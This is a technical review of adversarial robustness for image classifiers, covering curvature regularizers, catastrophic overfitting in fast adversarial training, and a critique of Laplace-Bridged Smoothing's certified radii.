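Training a ResNet-18 with this penalty for 20 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data raised its accuracy under attack from 0.0 to 36.3 percent, compared with 43.7 percent for adversarial training. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 94.9 to 81.2 percent. On a wider network, an attack that uses no gradients left 44.5 percent of images correctly classified, while a gradient-based attack left 41.1 percent, so the network's robustness was not merely due to uninformative gradients.

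CURE's penalty is limited for Gaussian noise because it measures how the gradient changes along only one direction, while the shift in the average margin depends on the sum of the curvatures in all 3,072. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the Frobenius norm of the Hessian also fell during training. But the sum of the curvatures can be up to √d, or about 55, times that norm, so many small curvatures of the same sign can still add up to a large shift.

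### Penalizing the remainder

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalized the linear model's error directly. If ρ is the largest change allowed in any pixel value, their measure is

γ = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|,

with the maximum taken over all allowed perturbations δ. This is the largest remainder of the loss within the attack's range. Local linearity regularization (LLR) adds

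λγ + μ|δ*ᵀ∇ℓ(x)|

to the loss, where δ* is the perturbation with the largest remainder and λ and μ are weights. The reason for having both terms is the inequality

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ.

When γ and the gradient term are both small, the loss is nearly linear and not steep. The inequality would support a certificate if γ were known, but Qin and colleagues search for the maximum that defines it with only a few gradient steps, which can miss it.

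On ImageNet at ρ = 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with LLR classified 47.0 percent of images correctly under a strong attack, compared with 39.7 percent after adversarial training. LLR training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware because it needed 2 attack steps per image rather than 30. At ρ = 16/255, LLR's accuracy under attack was 6.1 percent, about the same as adversarial training's 6.3 percent, and its clean accuracy fell to 51.2 percent. Qin and colleagues suspect that perturbations of this size are too large, since they visibly add parts of other objects to the image.

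*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) penalizes a proved upper bound on curvature, as Singla and Feizi had done. The bound is easy to compute when every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because it is then the sum of the layers' curvature bounds. Such a bound also holds between the sampled points, where CURE's finite difference can miss a sharply curved region.

### Catastrophic overfitting

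The cheapest form of adversarial training assumes that the loss is already linear. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) perturbs an image by

δ = ρ · sign(∇ℓ(x)),

which is the worst allowed perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the attack's range. It takes a single step, whereas projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient several times.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a ResNet-18 trained on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 at ρ = 8/255. For about 23 epochs (passes through the training data), the network resisted FGSM and PGD attacks to a similar degree. Then, within one epoch, its accuracy rose from 43.5 to 86.7 percent under FGSM and fell from 40.1 to 0.0 percent under PGD. The average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy dropped from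 0.95 to 0.05. This collapse is known as catastrophic overfitting. Training with two attack steps may not prevent it. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with one or two steps had 0.0 percent accuracy under a strong attack, while those trained with four had 45.9 percent. The remainder γ was around 10 for the collapsed networks and around 0.1 for the others.

An FGSM example tests the loss at only one distance along one direction. The network can lower its loss there by becoming more nonlinear, so that the gradient at the image no longer points towards the perturbations that raise the loss most. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) show this by attacking a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths. Its accuracy was high at 6/255, near the 8/255 used in training, but dropped sharply at 2/255, although a shorter step should be a weaker attack.

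Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, so it does not require depth. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies small random noise, and nearly half of its ReLU units switched on when they perturbed the image. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine between gradients from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse of deep networks to particular filters.

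Their remedy, GradAlign, adds the penalty

1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + ε)),

where ε is uniform noise between −ρ and ρ in each coordinate. The cosine depends on the directions of the gradients but not on their lengths. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the margin times a factor that depends on confidence, so a network cannot lower this penalty just by scaling up its scores.

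Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared GradAlign with CURE and with a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient, adding each to FGSM training on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, averaged over five runs.

| Training | ρ = 8/255 | ρ = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM only | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM and gradient-length penalty | 46.7% | 13.6% |
| FGSM and CURE | 47.3% | 25.4% |
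| FGSM and GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| 10-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% |

At 8/255, all three penalties prevented the collapse. At 16/255, results with the gradient-length penalty varied between runs with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, while the two penalties that compare gradients at different points gave consistent results. Keeping gradients small therefore works reliably only over the shorter range. GradAlign roughly triples the training time of FGSM.

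### Cheaper remedies and recent results

Starting the FGSM step from a random point was already a popular remedy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it works mainly by shortening the perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. At ρ = 8/255, shortening the step to 7/255 without a random start gave 45.4 percent accuracy under PGD, against 45.6 percent with one. Training with the random start still collapsed at 10/255.

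Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, simplified GradAlign. Aligning the scores at the two points, rather than the gradients, halved the training time and improved robustness. They could then remove the alignment and keep only the noise on the images, which returns the method to training with noise. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) instead adapts the LLR remainder to single-step training.

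These remedies do not work on every dataset. On the medical dataset PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues found that N-FGSM, a method with stronger random starts, kept only 1.9 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Their method, SORA, reached 35.5 percent. It estimates the curvature of the loss from gradients that training already computes, and shortens the attack step when the curvature is high. On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always used the longest step allowed, which suggests that the loss there stayed nearly linear over the attack's range.

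Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that PGD accuracy collapsed from 45 to 0.5 percent in one epoch, with most of the drop occurring within 75 training batches. Between two sets of weights saved 100 batches apart, accuracy on clean images rose from 73 to 80 percent, PGD accuracy fell from 44 to 11 percent, and the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from their running average to the collapsed values. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5 percent while the network lost 69 to 77 percent of its robustness, so gradient descent on that loss has almost no tendency to reverse the collapse.

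The running average of the weights remained robust, so Pan resets the network to it whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. The resulting networks had 50.5 percent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the method slightly outperformed multi-step training with about half the computation.

The cause of the collapse is still in dispute. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a planted trigger pattern instead of the image's content. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links it to gradients that concentrate on few pixels. In a control experiment in the 2025 paper, FGSM training collapsed in one of three runs with the same settings, so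 a single successful run is weak evidence that a method is reliable.

None of these successes extends linearity to noise with σ = 0.25. Uniform noise between −8/255 and 8/255 has a standard deviation of 0.018, about a fourteenth as large. A network whose gradients align well over this range may still have strongly curved outputs over the distance that certification noise covers.

### Checks with more than one gradient

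The length of the gradient at the clean input cannot distinguish a flat network from one with masked gradients. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, compared gradient length with several other measures on CIFAR-10 networks. In the table, the linearization error is the linear model's error in the predicted class's score, relative to the true score. The cosine is between the FGSM and PGD perturbations. The error, cosine and accuracies are all for ρ = 8/255.

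| Network | Gradient length | Linearization error | Cosine | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.068 | 3.9 | 0.06 | 43% | 0% |
| FGSM-trained, collapsed | 0.397 | 3.4 | 0.07 | 73% | 0% |
| Jacobian penalty, strongest | 0.025 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 18.5% | 10% |
| PGD-trained | 0.020 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 35% | 27.5% |
| CURE | 0.012 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 40.5% | 33.5% |
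| Feature Scatter | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.48 | 71.5% | 39% |

A network trained with Feature Scatter, a published defence, has almost the same gradient length as the PGD-trained network, but its linearization error is nearly five times as large. Its accuracy also falls much further when the attack becomes stronger. The Jacobian penalty makes the network more linear at 8/255, but at 16/255 the linearization error rises to 2.4, compared with 0.57 for PGD training and 0.45 for CURE. Gomes cautions that these measures vary with the network's architecture, so each comparison needs a reliable robust network with the same one.

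Longer ordinary training can also mask gradients. A ResNet-18 trained for 20 epochs kept 3 percent accuracy under FGSM, while one trained for 100 epochs kept 43 percent and had a loss gradient about a quarter as long. PGD reduced both to zero. Comparing a weak attack with a strong one exposes this masking only if the strong attack is strong enough. Pan's collapsed network kept 86 percent accuracy under a three-step attack but failed under a ten-step one.

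Comparing gradients at two points is cheaper than running a strong attack. Teymourian and colleagues take the cosine between the gradient at the start of the FGSM step and the gradient at its end, both of which training already computes. For a short step of length α along v, one minus this cosine is approximately

½α²‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖∇ℓ‖²,

where (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv perpendicular to the gradient. In one run, the cosine began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

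At the noise levels used for certification, the linear model can be inaccurate even when the cosine between the clean and noisy gradients is close to 1. In the running example with a curvature of −0.01 in every direction, noise at σ = 0.25 changes the margin's gradient, which has length 4, by a vector of length 0.14. The cosine is therefore 0.999, but the linear model predicts a survival probability of 0.977 instead of 0.85.

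Averaging the scores at opposite noisy points, m(x + ε) and m(x − ε), and subtracting m(x) does reveal this error, because the linear term cancels and the effect of curvature remains. In this example, a single pair gives −0.96 to within a few hundredths, using three runs of the network. When the curvature is concentrated in a few directions, the result varies more from pair to pair, so more pairs are needed.

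## What a loose approximation does to a certified radius

An error of a few percentage points in a survival probability matters little when ranking images by robustness. It matters much more when the estimate is used as the top-class probability p in the smoothing formula, R = σΦ⁻¹(p). The formula gives a certified radius only if p is the true probability or a proved lower bound on it, and the linear model provides neither.

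### The noise level cancels

For two classes, the linear model predicts a survival probability of Φ(m/(σ‖g‖)). Inserting this into the smoothing formula gives

R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(m/(σ‖g‖))) = σ · m/(σ‖g‖) = m/‖g‖.

Under the linear approximation, the top-class probability is Φ(m/(σ‖g‖)), where m is the margin and g its gradient at the clean input. Substituting this into the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) cancels σ and leaves m/‖g‖, the first-order distance to the base classifier's decision boundary. Cohen and colleagues derive the same cancellation for a linear classifier, where m/‖g‖ is the exact distance, so smoothing certifies all of it. For a nonlinear network, m/‖g‖ is an estimate and can be too large.

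With several rival classes, the cancellation is only approximate. The probability that the predicted class outscores all of them cannot exceed the smallest of the probabilities that it outscores each one, so the radius is at most the smallest mᵢ/‖gᵢ‖. The radius approaches that value as σ shrinks.

In the running example, the linear estimate gives a radius of 0.5 at every noise level. The table compares this radius with the radius that follows from the true probability when the network has a curvature of −0.01 in every direction.

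| Noise level σ | Linear estimate of p | Radius from the estimate | True p | Radius from the true p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.99997 | 0.50 | 0.9998 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.977 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.50 | 0.18 | none |

At σ = 0.25, a certified radius of 0.5 would be false, because a step of 0.27 against the gradient brings the average noisy margin just below zero. More than half of the noisy copies then change class, which changes the vote. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier predicts the rival class even at the clean image, but the linear estimate still certifies the original class.

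The figure of 0.5 is almost correct for the base network, whose boundary is 0.4997 away. But a smoothing certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies of the input, and curvature across 3,072 directions brings the vote's boundary much closer.

If the curvature is +0.01 instead, the average noisy margin rises to 2.96 and the true probability supports a radius of 0.74, so the linear estimate of 0.5 is conservative. The margin and gradient at the clean input are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine which case applies.

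A proof that the curvature never exceeds 0.01 in magnitude would make the radius of 0.26 sound. But the same proof would certify a radius of 0.4997 for the base network directly, so smoothing only reduces the certified radius here.

### Small errors near one

Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1, so it magnifies errors in high probabilities. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999, a change of less than one percentage point, increases the radius by a third, from 2.33σ to 3.09σ. Overstating p by 0.001 adds only 0.003σ to the radius when p is 0.5 and 0.006σ when p is 0.9, but it adds 0.21σ when p is 0.998.

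A linear model with a small average error in class probabilities can still give a certified radius that is much too large. Petersen and colleagues measured an average error of 0.037 at σ = 0.1. An error of that size can turn a true probability of 0.95 into 0.987, which lengthens the radius by 35 percent, from 1.64σ to 2.23σ. If the linear model puts the margin six standard deviations above zero instead of the correct three, the probability barely changes, but the radius doubles.

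When p is near 1, sampling limits how much the radius can be overstated, because 100,000 noisy copies can certify at most about 3.8σ. A formula has no such limit. It can return p = 0.999999 from a single run of the network, which corresponds to a radius of 4.75σ. Certifying that radius by sampling would take about 6.9 million noisy copies, all with the same label.

### How Laplace-Bridged Smoothing works

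*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, by Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, builds a certification method called Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS) on an estimate of this kind. LBS replaces the noisy runs of the network with samples from a surrogate Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. The Dirichlet has one positive parameter αₖ for each class. The average probability of class k is αₖ divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum concentrates the distribution more tightly around those averages.

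The method has six steps:

1. Run the network once on the clean image and record its features, the outputs of the layer before the scores. Linearize these features with their Jacobian.
2. Treat the scores as Gaussian. Their mean is the clean scores, and their covariance combines the propagated input noise with an estimate of how uncertain the last layer's weights are.
3. Convert the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution with a fixed formula, the Laplace bridge.
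4. Draw 100,000 lists of class probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution. Count how often the class with the largest αₖ also has the largest probability on the list.
5. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound from that count.
6. Abstain if the bound is one half or less. Otherwise, insert it into σΦ⁻¹(p) and report the radius.

If the last layer's weights are treated as known, the covariance in the second step is σ²JJᵀ, the usual result for the linear model. Uncertainty about the weights widens the Gaussian, but ordinary smoothing has no such uncertainty because its base network is fixed. The mean is not corrected for curvature, so the method has the same error that lowers the survival probability from 0.977 to 0.85 in the running example.

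The Laplace bridge sets

αₖ = (1 − 2/C + S exp(μₖ)/C²) / vₖ,

where C is the number of classes, μₖ and vₖ are the mean and variance of score k, and S is the sum of exp(−μⱼ) over all classes. The formula goes back to an approximation that David MacKay published in 1998. Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig (2020), in *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks*, applied it to networks with uncertain weights, where the usual method draws many scores from a Gaussian and passes each through softmax. The bridge was about 400 times as fast as drawing 1,000 such samples, and it was about as good at detecting images from unfamiliar datasets.

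Detecting unfamiliar images is less demanding than certification. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that the bridge has "no analytic error estimate". They also derive a condition under which a more variable score makes the predicted class probability more variable, as it should. The condition held in 99.8 percent of cases for a CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-10 test images, but in only 16.6 percent for a CIFAR-100 network shown photographs of house numbers. *Laplace Redux* (2021) adds that the bridge ignores correlations between scores, which help determine how much each margin varies.

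### The case for the method

Lin and colleagues want to remove two obstacles to using randomized smoothing. One is noise training, which adds computation to training, can lower accuracy on clean images and prevents users from certifying a network they already have. The other is the need for tens of thousands of noisy runs per image. A small device in a robot or vehicle often cannot process these in large batches as a server can, and it may have to certify decisions in real time.

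The reported savings are largest on such devices. The table gives the time per CIFAR-10 image when both methods use 100,000 samples.

| Device and network | Ordinary smoothing | LBS | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-110 | 91.8 s | 2.8 s | 33 times |
| Jetson Orin Nano, SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 1.2 s | 28 times |
| Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 1.4 s | 494 times |
| Raspberry Pi 4, ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 0.9 s | 267 times |

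On a server with A100 graphics processors, LBS took 0.7 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 10.8 seconds for an ImageNet image, while ordinary smoothing took 9.8 and 123.5 seconds. Before certifying any images, LBS has to estimate the uncertainty of the last layer's weights from the training data. Hobbhahn and colleagues needed about 29 seconds for a calculation of this kind on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) is even faster per image, with a reported speedup of nearly 600 times, but it has to train a second network to predict the class counts. Lin and colleagues report that preparing that network's training data takes 180 to 190 hours.

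The reported certified accuracy is also high. At σ = 0.5, LBS certified 75.2 percent of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1 using a network never trained on noise, whereas ordinary smoothing certified 21.8 percent even with noise training. Lin and colleagues report similar results for DenseNet-161 and EfficientNet-B0, and for other ways of measuring a perturbation.

The speedups are relative to sampling with a fixed budget of 100,000 noisy copies, but sampling can use far fewer. In the 1.4 seconds that LBS needs on the Raspberry Pi, SqueezeNet can process about 200 noisy copies. If all 200 receive the same label, ordinary smoothing certifies a radius of 1.8σ. Voráček's betting method, which gives the standard guarantee, took 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 24.9 seconds on ImageNet in the same server tests, so LBS was only about twice as fast.

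The method is fast because it replaces the noisy runs of the network with a linearization. The bridge adds little speed, because the method still draws 100,000 samples after applying it. For ten classes, it could draw the same number directly from the Gaussian with almost no computation, much as the estimators of Han and colleagues do.

### What the proofs cover

A smoothing certificate can be wrong when its assumptions don't hold. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček et al., 2022) shows that rounding errors alone can invalidate one. In the paper's example, ordinary smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around a point that has an adversarial example at distance 0.8. LBS departs much further from the assumptions, because its samples do not come from the noisy network.

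| Step in LBS | What limits the error |
|---|---|
| From the network to linearized features | Nothing proved |
| From linearized features to Gaussian scores | Exact if the weights are known, otherwise an approximation |
| From Gaussian scores to the Dirichlet surrogate | A theorem for small score covariance |
| From the surrogate to a sampled lower bound | Clopper–Pearson, with the stated confidence |

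The confidence level accounts only for sampling error. In ordinary smoothing, each sample is the base classifier's label for a noisy image, so the bound applies to the true top-class probability. In LBS, the same calculation bounds the surrogate's probability. Drawing more samples brings the bound closer to that probability but doesn't reduce its difference from the true one.

In the theorem, Lin and colleagues state that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the Gaussian-based class probabilities and the Dirichlet surrogate is at most a constant times the size of the score covariance, plus smaller terms. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. They argue that the covariance is small in the cases that matter for certification, but it isn't small in the running example, where the margin's variance is 1 at σ = 0.25 and 4 at σ = 0.5.

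Even a small divergence could allow large errors in the radius. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with a divergence of 0.001 can disagree about a probability by up to 0.022. An error of that size could raise p from 0.977 to 0.9996, and the radius from 2σ to about 3.4σ. The theorem gives no value for its constant, so nobody can subtract the error from p before computing the radius.

The proof also has a gap, because it chooses Dirichlet parameters that match both the mean and the covariance of the class probabilities. With three or more classes, such parameters usually do not exist, because a Dirichlet distribution has only one parameter per class. The algorithm uses the bridge formula instead, for which the claimed convergence can fail. Suppose the leading class's score exceeds its rival's by 2 and has eight times the variance. The formula then gives α₁/α₂ = e²/8 ≈ 0.92, so the surrogate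 gives the rival the higher mean probability. Shrinking the noise leaves this ratio unchanged, although the true survival probability approaches 1.

### False certificates for a linear classifier

A linear classifier isolates the error of the bridge, because the linearization is then exact. Take the running example, give the two classes scores of m/2 and −m/2, and treat the weights as known. With s = σ‖g‖ for the standard deviation of the margin, the bridge formula simplifies to

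α₁ = (1 + eᵐ)/s² and α₂ = (1 + e⁻ᵐ)/s².

The surrogate's survival probability is the chance that the first class receives a probability above one half. The table compares it with the exact value.

| Noise level σ | True p | Surrogate's p | Radius from the surrogate | True distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.977 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.944 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.691 | 0.893 | 1.24 | 0.50 |

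The surrogate overstates the survival probability at all three noise levels. A Gaussian margin is symmetric about its mean, whereas the margin implied by the Dirichlet distribution is skewed towards large values, so the surrogate underestimates the probability that the prediction changes. The noise level also no longer cancels out of the radius, so more noise produces a larger radius for the same classifier. With 100,000 samples, the Clopper–Pearson bound lowers these radii only slightly, to about 0.65 in the first row.

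The surrogate also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying both scores by ten does not change the true survival probability or distance, but it makes the surrogate's probability practically 1, because α₁ grows exponentially with the margin while s² grows only a hundredfold. At σ = 0.25, LBS would then return its maximum radius of about 0.95, nearly twice the true distance.

Uncertainty about the weights would lower these numbers somewhat, but the amount depends on the training data and the last layer, not on the size of the error.

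### Two readings of the CIFAR-10 results

The reported results suggest that real networks suffer from the same problem. The table shows certified accuracy at σ = 0.5.

| Dataset and method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary smoothing, no noise training | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary smoothing, noise training | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-10, LBS, no noise training | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |
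| ImageNet, ordinary smoothing, no noise training | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary smoothing, noise training | 56.5% | 45.4% | 34.6% |
| ImageNet, LBS, no noise training | 67.0% | 58.2% | 46.5% |

LBS can be read as a faster way to certify the usual Gaussian-smoothed classifier, and Lin and colleagues present it as a reformulation of randomized smoothing. Under this reading, a radius of 1 at σ = 0.5 means that at least Φ(2), or 97.7 percent, of an image's noisy copies keep their label. LBS gives this radius for three quarters of the CIFAR-10 images. When a network trained without noise was sampled, no image reached 97.7 percent, and only 8.4 percent of images had a correct majority, slightly below random guessing among ten classes.

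If both rows describe the same network, at least 66.8 of the 75.2 percentage points are false certificates. For those images, the smoothed classifier does not return the certified class even on the unperturbed input. Abstentions can explain almost none of the difference, since with 100,000 copies ordinary smoothing abstains only if the top-class probability is below about 0.505. At the stated error rate, at most about one certificate in 1,000 should be false.

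The comparison therefore depends on whether the networks match. For CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 with Cohen and colleagues' recipe, but without the noise. They do not say whether the ordinary-smoothing rows use the same trained network. The architecture is probably the same, because their noise-trained results (63.4, 41.4 and 21.8 percent) are close to Cohen and colleagues' results for a ResNet-110 at σ = 0.5 (66, 43 and 22 percent). For ImageNet, LBS used a vision transformer, while the ordinary-smoothing results resemble earlier results for a ResNet-50, so that comparison may mix two architectures.

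A different training run could not plausibly explain the CIFAR-10 gap. For 75 percent of images, the LBS network would have to correctly classify 97.7 percent of heavily noisy copies without having been trained on noise. Networks of the same design that were trained on exactly this noise do so for only 22 percent of images.

The effect of noise training is further evidence that the surrogate does not track the true probability. Noise training raises the share of images with a correct majority under ordinary smoothing from 8.4 to 63.4 percent, so a good estimate of p should rise sharply too. But Lin and colleagues found that LBS certifies slightly fewer images after noise training. They explain that this training makes the classes' scores closer together and more variable, which takes the surrogate out of the range where it is accurate. The linear example suggests another explanation, that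 the surrogate is higher when scores are large, whether or not they stay large under noise.

One could settle the question for any one network by running it on 100 noisy copies of each image that LBS certifies at radius 1 and checking whether about 98 or more keep their label. This would take a thousandth as many noisy runs as a full smoothing certificate.

The other reading treats LBS as a new classifier that returns the class with the largest αₖ, without voting over noisy images. Its certificates then need not match the sampled ones. But the smoothing theorem applies to true Gaussian averages, for which σΦ⁻¹(p) changes by at most the distance between two inputs. Lin and colleagues do not prove this property for the surrogate's probability, and it fails for the linear classifier. At σ = 0.25, the surrogate's σΦ⁻¹(p) falls from 0.66 at the clean input to zero at the boundary, which is 0.5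 away.

In that two-class example, the new classifier always chooses the same class as the base network, because α₁ exceeds α₂ exactly when the margin is positive. A certificate for the new classifier therefore also holds for the base network. If the same is usually true for CIFAR-10, the results would mean that an ordinary network resists perturbations of length 1 on three quarters of the images. In Brau and colleagues' example, by contrast, the decision boundary of an ordinary ResNet-56 was about 0.07 from the image.

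As of December 2026, no published reply or revision appears to address these conflicts. The method may still be useful for ranking images, but neither reading supports calling its radii certified.

Users who cannot retrain their network can use denoised smoothing, which has a valid proof. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) presents methods to ease the trade-off between certified robustness and accuracy in denoised smoothing. However, the denoiser slows each noisy run, so computing time on small devices remains a problem.

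### Sound uses of linear estimates

A linear estimate that only decides what to sample and how much cannot produce a false certificate, because the sampled count still determines the radius. A poor estimate wastes computation or leaves safe images uncertified.

Choosing σ is one such decision. The linear model alone is no help, because it predicts the same radius at every noise level. It becomes useful together with a measurement of the mean shift, which a few opposite pairs of noisy copies can provide. In the running example, curvature lowers the average margin by 15.4σ², so the radius that the true probability supports is about

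(2 − 15.4σ²)/4.

This favours small σ, while the limit of 3.8σ for 100,000 copies favours large σ. The two meet near σ = 0.12. At σ = 0.125, ordinary sampling would typically certify a radius of about 0.42, compared with 0.26 at σ = 0.25. The estimate avoids the need to run a full certification at several noise levels.

An analyst can safely choose one σ for a whole dataset this way, using images set aside for the purpose. Choosing a different σ for each test image can invalidate the certificate. *Certifiably Robust Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing via Lipschitz Standard Deviation Networks* calls the radii of one earlier method "mathematically invalid" for this reason.

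They restore the proof by limiting how fast σ may change from one input to the next. If σ changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance and never falls below σ_min, their slope limit for Φ⁻¹(p) is roughly

(1 + ℓ√(2d)) / σ_min.

The factor √(2d) appears because a change in σ alters the length of the noise in all d directions. The factor is about 78 for a CIFAR-10 image, so allowing σ to change by 0.01 per unit of distance shrinks the certified radius by about 45 percent. Bergstrom and colleagues set the limit ℓ to 0.5 and σ_min to 0.65 in their MNIST experiment. With those values the formula gives a radius of at most about 0.15, so the much larger radii they plot require a σ that varies far less than the limit permits.

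Sun and colleagues avoid this penalty by keeping σ constant within each certified ball. On ImageNet, their method improved certified accuracy by a relative 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 percent at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A linear estimate could help train the classifier that selects σ, since the certificate does not depend on how that classifier was trained.

Linear estimates can also help allocate samples. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) sets the number of noisy copies separately for each image, whereas earlier methods draw the same number for every image. In server tests by Lin and colleagues, this cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 6.6 seconds, but certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 41.4 to 39.3 percent.

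A linear estimate could supply the initial guess for such a method. If it predicts p = 0.977 at σ = 0.25, a thousand copies are usually enough to certify a radius of 0.4, which requires the true p to exceed Φ(1.6) = 0.945. A radius of 0.49 requires p above 0.975, and distinguishing that from 0.977 takes about 46,000 copies. Unless the program uses a confidence sequence, it must fix the number of copies before it reads any of the labels it will count. If the guess is wrong because the network is curved, the program certifies a smaller radius or abstains.

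Screening saves the most compute when only a few images are likely to pass. One run of the network and one backward pass give the margin m over the closest rival class and its gradient g, using about as much compute as three runs. An analyst who needs a radius of 0.5 can skip images with m/‖g‖ near 0.1 and count them as uncertified. Some of them might have passed, since curvature can also raise the noisy margin, but the reported certified accuracy is still a valid lower bound. CLEVER scores could also be used for screening, because an overestimate here only adds some extra sampling.

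Screening with the linear model alone works poorly for a network that has not trained on noise, because the model may label most images safe even though their class loses the vote among noisy copies. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first draws 100 noisy copies to select the class to count, and these copies also identify such images with little computation. If fewer than half of them agree on a class, the program can usually stop before drawing the other 100,000.
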